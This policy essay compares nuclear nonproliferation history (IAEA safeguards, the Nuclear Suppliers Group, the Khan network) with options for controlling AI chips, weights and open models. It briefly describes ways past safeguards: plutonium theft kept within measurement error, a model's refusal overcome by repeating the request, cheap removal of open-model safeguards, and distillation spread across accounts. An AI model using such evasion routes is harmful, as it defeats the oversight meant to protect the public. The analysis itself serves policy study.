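American officials disagreed about Euratom. The State Department had supported it since the 1950s as a step towards European unity, while the Atomic Energy Commission feared that it would undermine the IAEA. Spurgeon Keeny at the White House worried that other regions might follow the precedent and ask for a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". Adrian Fisher of the arms control agency proposed that Euratom should act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA like its outside auditors, but Euratom's members could not agree on this. In March 1967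 the Americans suggested giving Euratom three years to reach an agreement with the IAEA, after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The West German government rejected that too, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable.

The negotiators found a solution later that year, on a cable-car ride in the mountains above Lake Geneva. Timerbaev suggested that countries could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom, and the two agencies could settle later how much each would inspect.

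Bunn drafted a complete article around the idea, and the Soviet side amended it. Neither delegation had permission to change its position, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The ruse nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow called the text the "Roshchin plan" and Gromyko called it the "Foster plan". Rusk knew what had happened, but many of his officials did not. Washington's allies also heard that the draft was Soviet. *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Schaetzel, 1967), an American memorandum to Euratom, accepted the "Soviet" draft on the ground that it would let Euratom's non-nuclear members negotiate together.

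Some NATO governments objected that the draft article covered nuclear plants as well as materials. The Americans rewrote it in November to cover only materials, and Moscow eventually agreed because inspectors would still have to visit a reactor to check the fuel inside. Two senior State Department officials wanted to make inspection voluntary, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two other agencies opposed them. In December, President Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, urging him to accept the article. The co-chairmen presented it in January 1968.

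Euratom's members still had some leverage, because they could refuse to ratify the treaty until they liked the detailed rules. West Germany did not ratify until May 1975. Its officials had decided early in 1967 to press for automatic instruments at key points in place of inspectors. The rules that the IAEA's board approved in 1971 partly met this demand, since they call for instruments at "strategic points" as far as technology permits.

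### How safeguards work

These rules appear in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the treaty. Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely.

The state begins by declaring all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and giving the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it. Mines and ore mills are exempt. The state and the IAEA divide the plants into "material balance areas", and the operator records whatever enters or leaves each one. The state reports these changes within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator also stops to measure everything actually present. The difference between the books and the count is the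 material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

If an area starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, the books show 60 kg. If the operator then finds 58 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. MUF is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and tanks.

Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements and samples, and check the instruments. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the state's information seems inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection at other locations. If it still cannot rule out diversion, its board can report the case to the UN Security Council.

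The model agreement also protects the state being inspected. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must keep commercial secrets confidential and cannot send an inspector the state objects to. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, though it must tell the IAEA.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

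| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other forms, such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

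How quickly inspectors need to detect a loss of nuclear material depends on how long a state would take to make bomb parts from it. A yearly check may be enough for ordinary reactor fuel, but a state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks.

Critics think the significant quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* discusses cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kg. It also points out that, oddly, the same uranium counts as more significant quantities once it is enriched further. A stock of 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into nearly 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or about three significant quantities.

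### A bomb's worth of error

Even if a bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium, a large plant can be hard to check. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent. At the end of the year its accounts are uncertain by 10 kg, which is more than enough for one bomb.

If the 10 kg is a standard deviation, an inspector who raises the alarm whenever more than 20 kg appears to be missing will raise a false alarm only about once in 44 years. But if someone steals 8 kg, the inspector will detect it only about 12 per cent of the time. To detect such a theft 95 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 5 per cent of years, the plant would need to cut its measurement error to about a quarter of 1 per cent.

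Checking more often helps detect a sudden theft. The plant handles about 83 kg a month, with a measurement error of about 0.8 kg, so a loss of 8 kg in one month would be obvious. But a patient thief could take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is within the error, and have 8 kg after a year.

The chance of detecting the theft from the yearly total depends on the kind of measurement error. If the errors are random and independent from month to month, they partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty over the year of 0.83 × √12, or about 2.9 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then look suspicious. But if one faulty instrument reads 1 per cent too high every month, the errors add up to the full 10 kg, which could hide the loss. Inspectors calibrate instruments and test their own samples partly to catch such errors.

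The IAEA lists other ways to hide a theft, including false shipping records, dummy fuel rods and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection. Seals and cameras can expose some of these tricks without any measurements, but only at plants the inspectors know about.

### The trigger list and India's test

Article III did not specify which equipment counted as specially designed for making fissile material. In 1971 a group of exporting countries began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to draw up a list. Because exporting anything on it triggered a requirement for safeguards, it became known as the trigger list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published the list in 1974.

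The list covered materials and equipment but not technology, such as the know-how for building an enrichment plant. Buyers had to accept safeguards on what they bought but could keep their other plants closed to inspectors. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, was not on the committee, and other exporters were reluctant to insist on safeguards if the French would sell without them.

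In May 1974 India, which had also refused to sign, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that the American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

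### Why Washington went to Moscow first

Kissinger was an unlikely champion of export controls, since he and President Nixon had been dismissive of the treaty. The State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting* records his worries on 12 July 1974 that exporters would compete for customers by offering "the least intrusive safeguards", and that if one supplier cut off a country for breaking the rules, another would take its place. One official estimated that for about 15 years nobody else could keep American-built reactors running. After that, the United States would need the other suppliers' help.

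The same reasoning led Kissinger to turn to the Soviet Union. He saw no sense in pressuring India if the Soviets would then pick up "some cheap support" there. Coe and Vaynman later put this problem at the centre of their theory. Kissinger told his staff to talk to the Soviets first, and in August he decided to approach Moscow and Paris before the other suppliers.

Soviet policy made this easier. Potter and Bidgood, in War on the Rocks, quote Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, who found "no export areas" in which the Soviet Union was less restrictive than the United States. As early as 1966, a senior Soviet nuclear official had told the Americans that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons would take stricter safeguards than the IAEA's. Moscow said nothing publicly about India's test, but a Soviet representative in Vienna complained privately that Washington was doing too little in response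 to the test. But the Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, so strict rules cost it few sales.

American officials wondered how Soviet leaders would feel about being the only communist government in a group of American allies. They planned to promise that the group would later include Soviet allies, and by December 1974 the Soviet Union had agreed to take part.

### French and West German sales

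France, which was selling reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, was harder to persuade. West Germany was negotiating a large sale to Brazil that included enrichment and reprocessing. It would join a suppliers' group only if France did.

French officials told the Americans that they did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves or gang up on countries outside the treaty. They also feared that the others would outvote them and make France look like a renegade. But France did not want to lose standing as more countries got nuclear weapons, and it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus, keep its meetings secret and leave existing contracts alone. Those contracts included the sales that worried Washington most, so it had to take them up with each government separately.

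Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union met in London in April 1975, and the press later called them the London Club. They argued mainly over whether a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants (full-scope safeguards). Canada wanted this, and the American proposals had originally included it. France refused because the rule would in effect impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had not signed it. Kissinger did not support Canada because he feared losing France.

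In November 1975 the seven agreed on guidelines. An exporter would ask the buyer to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, require IAEA safeguards for anything on the trigger list, and make sure the buyer protected the material from theft. The new list included technology for enrichment and reprocessing, and exporters would "exercise restraint" in selling it. They would also consult one another about sensitive sales. The guidelines were not legally binding. George Vest, the State Department official who negotiated them, told Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

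Seven more countries joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1976, among them East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. *Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (1976), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office report on that November's meeting, describes the Americans as unable to agree to anything until President-elect Carter took office. Carter then pushed for full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany still refused, and the French talked of leaving.

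The group agreed to publish its guidelines, partly to calm suspicions in developing countries that it was a secret cartel, and the IAEA released them in February 1978. The members then stopped meeting for more than a decade because they could not agree on what to do next.

### Iraq and the Khan network

Iraq had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for years. One of its methods used large electromagnets to separate the uranium. The Manhattan Project had used the same method, but the United States had largely abandoned it afterward, so exporters were not watching for the equipment. Iraq had also bought much ordinary industrial machinery from Western companies.

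The accounting had worked as intended, but inspectors mainly compared Iraq's reports with the sites it had declared. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it first needed a reason to be suspicious, and it had little information beyond what Iraq supplied. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started rushing to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which was under safeguards. The Gulf War stopped this before the uranium was ready.

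Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round the export rules. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and he took designs for its centrifuges home to Pakistan. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. In 1978 and 1979 British officials found that Khan's buyers were ordering inverters, which control the electricity supply to the centrifuges' motors. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, and the trigger list did not include such dual-use goods.

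Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using trading companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. The suppliers' guidelines assumed that governments would approve or refuse each sale, but Khan's partners were private businessmen who lied about what the parts were for, and many of them were in countries that had never joined the group.

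### The repairs

The London Club, by then called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, started meeting again in 1991. The following year it adopted a second list, for dual-use equipment, and finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. In 2008 the members exempted India from that condition, although the group had formed in response to India's nuclear test.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement. Countries that adopt it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of undeclared work. Since the early 2000s the agency has increasingly planned inspections around a country's whole nuclear industry rather than plant by plant.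 For instance, a country with no reprocessing plant could not quickly use the plutonium in its spent fuel unless it had built one in secret.

A state can refuse the Additional Protocol without breaking the treaty. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states with full safeguards agreements also had the protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use, because it had not finished looking for undeclared activities. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without the protocol.

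Export controls had a different gap, which Khan had exploited by working through countries with weak export laws. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control nuclear exports, including those outside the suppliers' group.

### Scarce material, visible plants and few suppliers

Safeguards were possible because fissile material is scarce and inspectors can measure it in kilograms. The plants that made it were also hard to hide. A plutonium reactor gives off a lot of heat, and early enrichment plants were enormous and needed vast amounts of electricity. Centrifuge plants are smaller and use much less power, which made them attractive to Pakistan and to Khan's customers.

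The number of suppliers changed even more. The seven governments that met in 1975 could control most of the trade if they agreed, although France alone could delay the other six. The group now has 48 members, and many companies outside the original seven countries can make precision parts. At Kissinger's meeting in 1974, one official warned that within 20 years enrichment "may be a backyard technology". He was too pessimistic, but he was right that the Americans had limited time to use their advantage.

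Khan's network took advantage of the smaller plants and the larger number of suppliers, but the scarcity of bomb material still limited what his customers could do. Libya had bought centrifuges, thousands of parts and a bomb design, but had not enriched any significant amount of uranium by the time it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003.

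## What could be controlled in AI: chips, model weights and access

Khan's customers still had to make their own fissile material, but a third party that obtained a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

### Training a model and copying one

Some rough arithmetic shows how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run a copy. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that several companies have already passed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might manage 40 per cent of that. The training then takes

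10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

which is about 32,000 chips running for three months. With their cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

Suppose the model has 2 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The weights would fill 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk, and someone could download them in under five hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Sixteen H200s, a later Nvidia chip with more memory, could run the model. Training it takes about 2,000 times as many chips as running one copy.

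A limit on chips could prevent almost everyone from training the model, yet a criminal group could still rent two servers and run a copy. The limit would be a bigger obstacle for a group that wanted to run thousands of copies at once.

Governments and companies could step in at several points between the chip factory and the user.

| Control point | Who holds it | What others can observe | How it leaks |
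|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced, with American and Japanese firms for other steps | Deliveries, because the machines are few and very large | Chinese substitutes, and cleverer use of older machines |
| AI chips | Nvidia and a few other designers, with TSMC in Taiwan making most of the best ones | Sales, but often not where a chip goes next | Smuggling and resale |
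| Large data centres | Mostly American and Chinese technology companies | Buildings and power use, but not what the chips are computing | Rental through intermediaries, or training split between sites |
| Closed weights | The developer | Very little | Theft and disloyal staff |
| Access through an interface | The developer and its cloud partners | Nothing directly, though the developer sees every request | False accounts and distillation |
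| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Very little | The developer has already released them |
| Published knowledge | Everyone | The publication itself | Nobody can withdraw it |

### Whether chips are AI's fissile material

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning no essential input that its holders can keep from everyone else. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get nuclear material except from its members. It adds that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

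Supporters of compute controls reply that few industries are as concentrated as advanced chipmaking. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Seven governments had to agree in London in 1975 before they could control most nuclear exports, but the Dutch government can withhold ASML's best machines by itself, and it has never allowed one to be exported to China.

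The commentary accepts that the industry is concentrated but questions whether this will last or help much. Smugglers already get advanced Nvidia chips into China. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of them. Chinese companies also have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If they halved the computing required for a given ability every year, the 32,000 chips needed in the example would fall to 16,000 after one year and 1,000 after five. Finally, if open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most purposes, including criminal and military ones, a country has less reason to stockpile chips.

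The commentary exaggerates the contrast with nuclear weapons by treating plutonium and enriched uranium as geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the plants that turn it into fissile material are hard to build, as chip factories are. The commentary acknowledges that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. The nuclear suppliers in the London Club never had much more than a temporary advantage either.

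The stronger objection to controlling AI is that anyone can copy a finished model, whereas each new bomb needs more plutonium. The concentration of the chip industry makes it easier to control who can train models, but does almost nothing to prevent copying.

Chips would also be an awkward basis for cooperation between Washington and Beijing, partly because American controls are aimed at China, and partly because nearly all the companies needed to make the most advanced chips are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. China has its own chip designers and factories, but it could add little to a joint control over the most advanced chips beyond stopping smugglers and limiting its own exports. By contrast, American and Chinese developers hold the weights of nearly all the most capable models.

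### Data centres and rented computing

A site with tens of thousands of AI chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building, a lot of cooling equipment and a grid connection that somebody has to approve. But from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an inspector would need access to the operator's records or to the machines themselves, and the operator would worry about its trade secrets, as West Germany's nuclear industry did.

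A developer without a data centre can rent one. For years, American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but generally did not stop those companies from remotely using the same chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. A renter can also work through a subsidiary in a third country.

A cloud company that rents out chips is better placed than any government to notice a large training run. It knows who is paying, how many chips are working together and for how long. A customer that uses 32,000 chips as a single machine for three months stands out, and a law could require the company to report it. The two powers could each impose such a rule on their own cloud companies without inspecting each other. But a customer renting sixteen chips to run a stolen or downloaded model looks like any other small business.

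### Weights behind an interface

As long as a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse a request, ban a user, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also withhold one ability from most customers and sell them the rest. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely but at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restrictions on chips could not be this precise, because the chips that could run a hacking model could also run a model used by a hospital.

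Controlling access to a model works only as long as nobody takes the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had put the weights on a public forum. The leaker had permission to have the file, whereas a developer such as OpenAI gives its weights to almost nobody outside the company. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer has to catch the thief in the act or find the copy in use. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, may show up as a shortage in the accounts.

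Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, does not require stealing the weights. The developer can look for unusual patterns in the questions it receives, but a careful customer can spread the questions over thousands of accounts. Limiting the riskiest abilities to a few known testers is a stronger defence because it leaves outsiders few answers to copy, but the developer gives up most of the income from those abilities.

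### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up all of these powers. Users benefit because they can run the model without sending their data to another company, adapt it to their own work, and count on it not changing or disappearing.

How long a dangerous ability remains available only through a developer's interface depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that, for each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

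AISI first gave the models 70 separate hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also put the models into simulated company networks and counted how many steps of a long attack they completed on their own. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI gives this test less weight because it has fewer networks than separate tasks and nobody defends the networks.

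AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

The open models also cost less to use, and refusals did little to limit their use. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

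AISI did not try especially hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It also cautioned that its results could not show whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence was mixed. According to Aspen Digital, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, performed better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the newest closed models.

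By September the gap looked smaller again. A joint report that November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described an American AI developer's warning about Zhipu's newest open model. The developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. A five-month gap is within AISI's range. The developer has a commercial interest in how people see its Chinese rivals, but the government's standards institute also rated the model the most capable open one yet for cyber work. The report adds that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

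### The House chairmen on Chinese models

The two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were mainly investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that the Chinese models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American developer offers a comparable open model.

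The companies' answers to the chairmen show how little anyone can observe of an open model after its release. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so spending figures reveal little about who uses the models. A company can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning its origin. Two congressional committees had to ask American companies which models they were running, so nobody is likely to keep track of copies held by groups that want to hide them.

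The chairmen mainly compare Chinese models to the equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, and later had to remove at a cost of billions. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years. They may be right, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. But their concern is dependence on China. Their first recommendation, a national effort to build American models that companies can download, would not keep dangerous abilities from third parties and could give them a second supplier.

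The chairmen also attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. If they are right, American companies could lengthen the gap that AISI measured by better policing the accounts on their services. Such policing would make little difference if Chinese developers are mostly making their own advances. AISI's tests cannot settle which explanation is correct because they measure only how capable a model is.

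### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries, in *Announcement No. 48* (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's own list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, exporters have to register before transferring the listed technologies abroad.

The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. It would also restrict the core technology of the largest models. According to the Chinese magazine article *No Escape Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), that restriction would apply to a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE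 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The restriction has a very large exception for technology that a developer has already open-sourced or published in an academic paper, so it does not cover the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. It does cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept it closed. The commerce ministry explained in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026) that future open releases would need a licence but would get it automatically and almost at once. Selling access through an interface would not need a licence.

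As a result, a Chinese developer would ordinarily have to apply for permission to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but would automatically have permission to publish the same model worldwide, where any third party could obtain it.

Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state media, defends the open release of model weights. It says American policy assumes AI is safe only in a few hands, and replies that testing a model for dangers takes far less computing than training one, so open release lets many more institutions look for problems. That is true, and AISI itself notes that some safety research needs the weights. But if a researcher finds a serious danger in an open model, no one can recall the copies already downloaded.

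The draft still matters for an agreement with the United States because the ministry listed among its concerns that "non-state actors" might obtain technology for generating malicious code, which it said could harm both China's security and everyone else's. Kissinger and Allison had assumed that Beijing had such a concern without showing that it did. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the abilities of models like Mythos have worried Beijing, though they have prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

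The other reason is that the draft would give Beijing a way to block a model's release. The government would hear about each release beforehand and issue a licence for it, and it could start refusing some licences by changing one word in the draft, "automatic". So far it has shown no sign of wanting to do this for open models. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under the temporary rules and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. However, AsiaOne mentions a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

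### What an agreement between two rivals would buy

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model in January. An open model would gain it between May and August, by AISI's estimate. Suppose also that the United States and China agree that their companies will not release the weights of such a model for a year. In October, a developer in a third country publishes a model with the same ability.

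The agreement was supposed to last until the following January, but it has delayed the open release only until October. That is a delay of two months if the ability would otherwise have come out in August, or five months if in May.

More generally, let L be the number of months before one of the two rivals' companies would have released the ability openly, H the length of the agreement, and X the number of months before the best developer outside it does so. The delay is

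min(H, X) − min(L, X).

With H at 12 and L between 4 and 7, everything depends on X.

| The outside developer releases in | The agreement buys |
|---|---|
| April | Nothing |
| June | At most 1 month |
| October | 2 to 5 months |
| The following January or later | 5 to 8 months |

If the outside developer is ready in October, the two rivals gain nothing by extending their agreement to two years. They would do better to bring that developer's government into the agreement. If the next-best outsider needs until December, the delay then grows to between four and seven months. The nuclear suppliers had the same problem with France, whose willingness to sell limited what the others could achieve.

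X also depends on what rivals do. Developers in other countries learn from Chinese open models and sometimes build directly on them, so withholding those models might slow these developers down. But customers who could no longer get the newest Chinese models would look for another supplier, which would give a French or Korean company a good reason to hurry. A thief could also end the delay early by posting stolen weights online, which would have the same effect as a release.

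For at least the first year, the agreement would mainly restrain Chinese companies. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and the leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models closed. Beijing would presumably ask for something in return.

A few extra months are worth having only if defenders can use them. For hacking they probably can, since software makers could repair the flaws that the closed model finds. AISI therefore calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the example, the agreement gives defenders nine months from January instead of four to seven.

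A few months would help less against AI that can design biological viruses. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers in that time, but people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched, because vaccines usually take longer than that to develop and distribute.

### Cryptographic findings

Sometimes the danger is a discovery made by a model, which may take only a few pages to write down. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks openly, since neither affected any system in use.

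The next discoveries did affect systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

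The companies present this as a way to gain time and point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. They want everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. If two companies with early warning and plenty of engineers need up to about half a year, a small hospital will need longer, and an extra two to five months could help it considerably.

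Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, doubts that anyone can keep such discoveries within one country or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, so that people have time to repair them. She opposes slowing the research, because that would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries and because cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' announcement supports her argument. Two competing laboratories each found weaknesses within a few months, though not necessarily the same ones, and a third could do so too.

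The companies could not keep even the existence of the weaknesses secret, because people will not replace working cryptography without a reason. But announcing that they exist encourages other laboratories to start looking. A laboratory with a good enough model may find the weaknesses without stealing a file or buying a restricted chip.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported what they had found to the US government. Washington might want Chinese laboratories to be equally careful so that criminals don't get hold of it, but it would be hard to ask for that without telling Beijing roughly what the laboratories should withhold. A flaw in widely used encryption is also valuable to any government that wants to read its rivals' messages. Of the dangerous capabilities that the two powers might want to keep from others, this may be the hardest for them to discuss.

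## Exchanging warnings and putting pressure on a suspect

A government that wants a rival's help against a third party usually has to reveal something it would rather keep secret. The Soviet Union did this in August 1977, when it told the United States that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear bomb. The two superpowers were then backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa, and their talks on limiting strategic weapons had stalled.

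### The Kalahari test site

South Africa had voted for the NPT in 1968 but not joined it. By 1977 it was running its own enrichment plant, which it kept closed to inspectors, and had dug two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert for underground nuclear tests. A Soviet reconnaissance satellite passed over the shafts on 3 and 4 July. The Kalahari is huge and mostly empty, so Moscow probably knew where to look. Potter and Bidgood, in War on the Rocks, think a Soviet spy in the South African navy had tipped it off.

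On 6 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asking President Carter to help prevent the test. Moscow sent similar messages to Britain, France and West Germany, and two days later its news agency published the accusation.

The United States checked the claim with its own satellites and found that the site did look like one for underground tests. Bidgood notes that an American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July, a month before the Soviet message, so the United States may already have had some of the evidence. The declassified documents don't show when American analysts studied the picture, or why both superpowers were looking at the site in the same week.

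The United States and its allies then demanded that South Africa promise not to test. France had the most leverage because French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station, and on 22 August the French foreign minister warned publicly of grave consequences. The next day Carter announced that South Africa had given assurances that it had no nuclear explosives, did not intend to develop any and would not carry out a test. Work at the site stopped. The Soviet Union had provided the warning, but it had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, and Western governments applied nearly all the pressure.

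Moscow risked exposing its spy by warning the Americans, who could reasonably have asked how it knew about the shafts. The spy was probably Dieter Gerhardt, a senior naval officer, who kept spying until the FBI arrested him in New York in January 1983, apparently on a lead from a Soviet defector and not because of the Kalahari affair. By confronting the South African government, Washington risked losing its help in ending white rule in Rhodesia and South Africa's own rule over Namibia.

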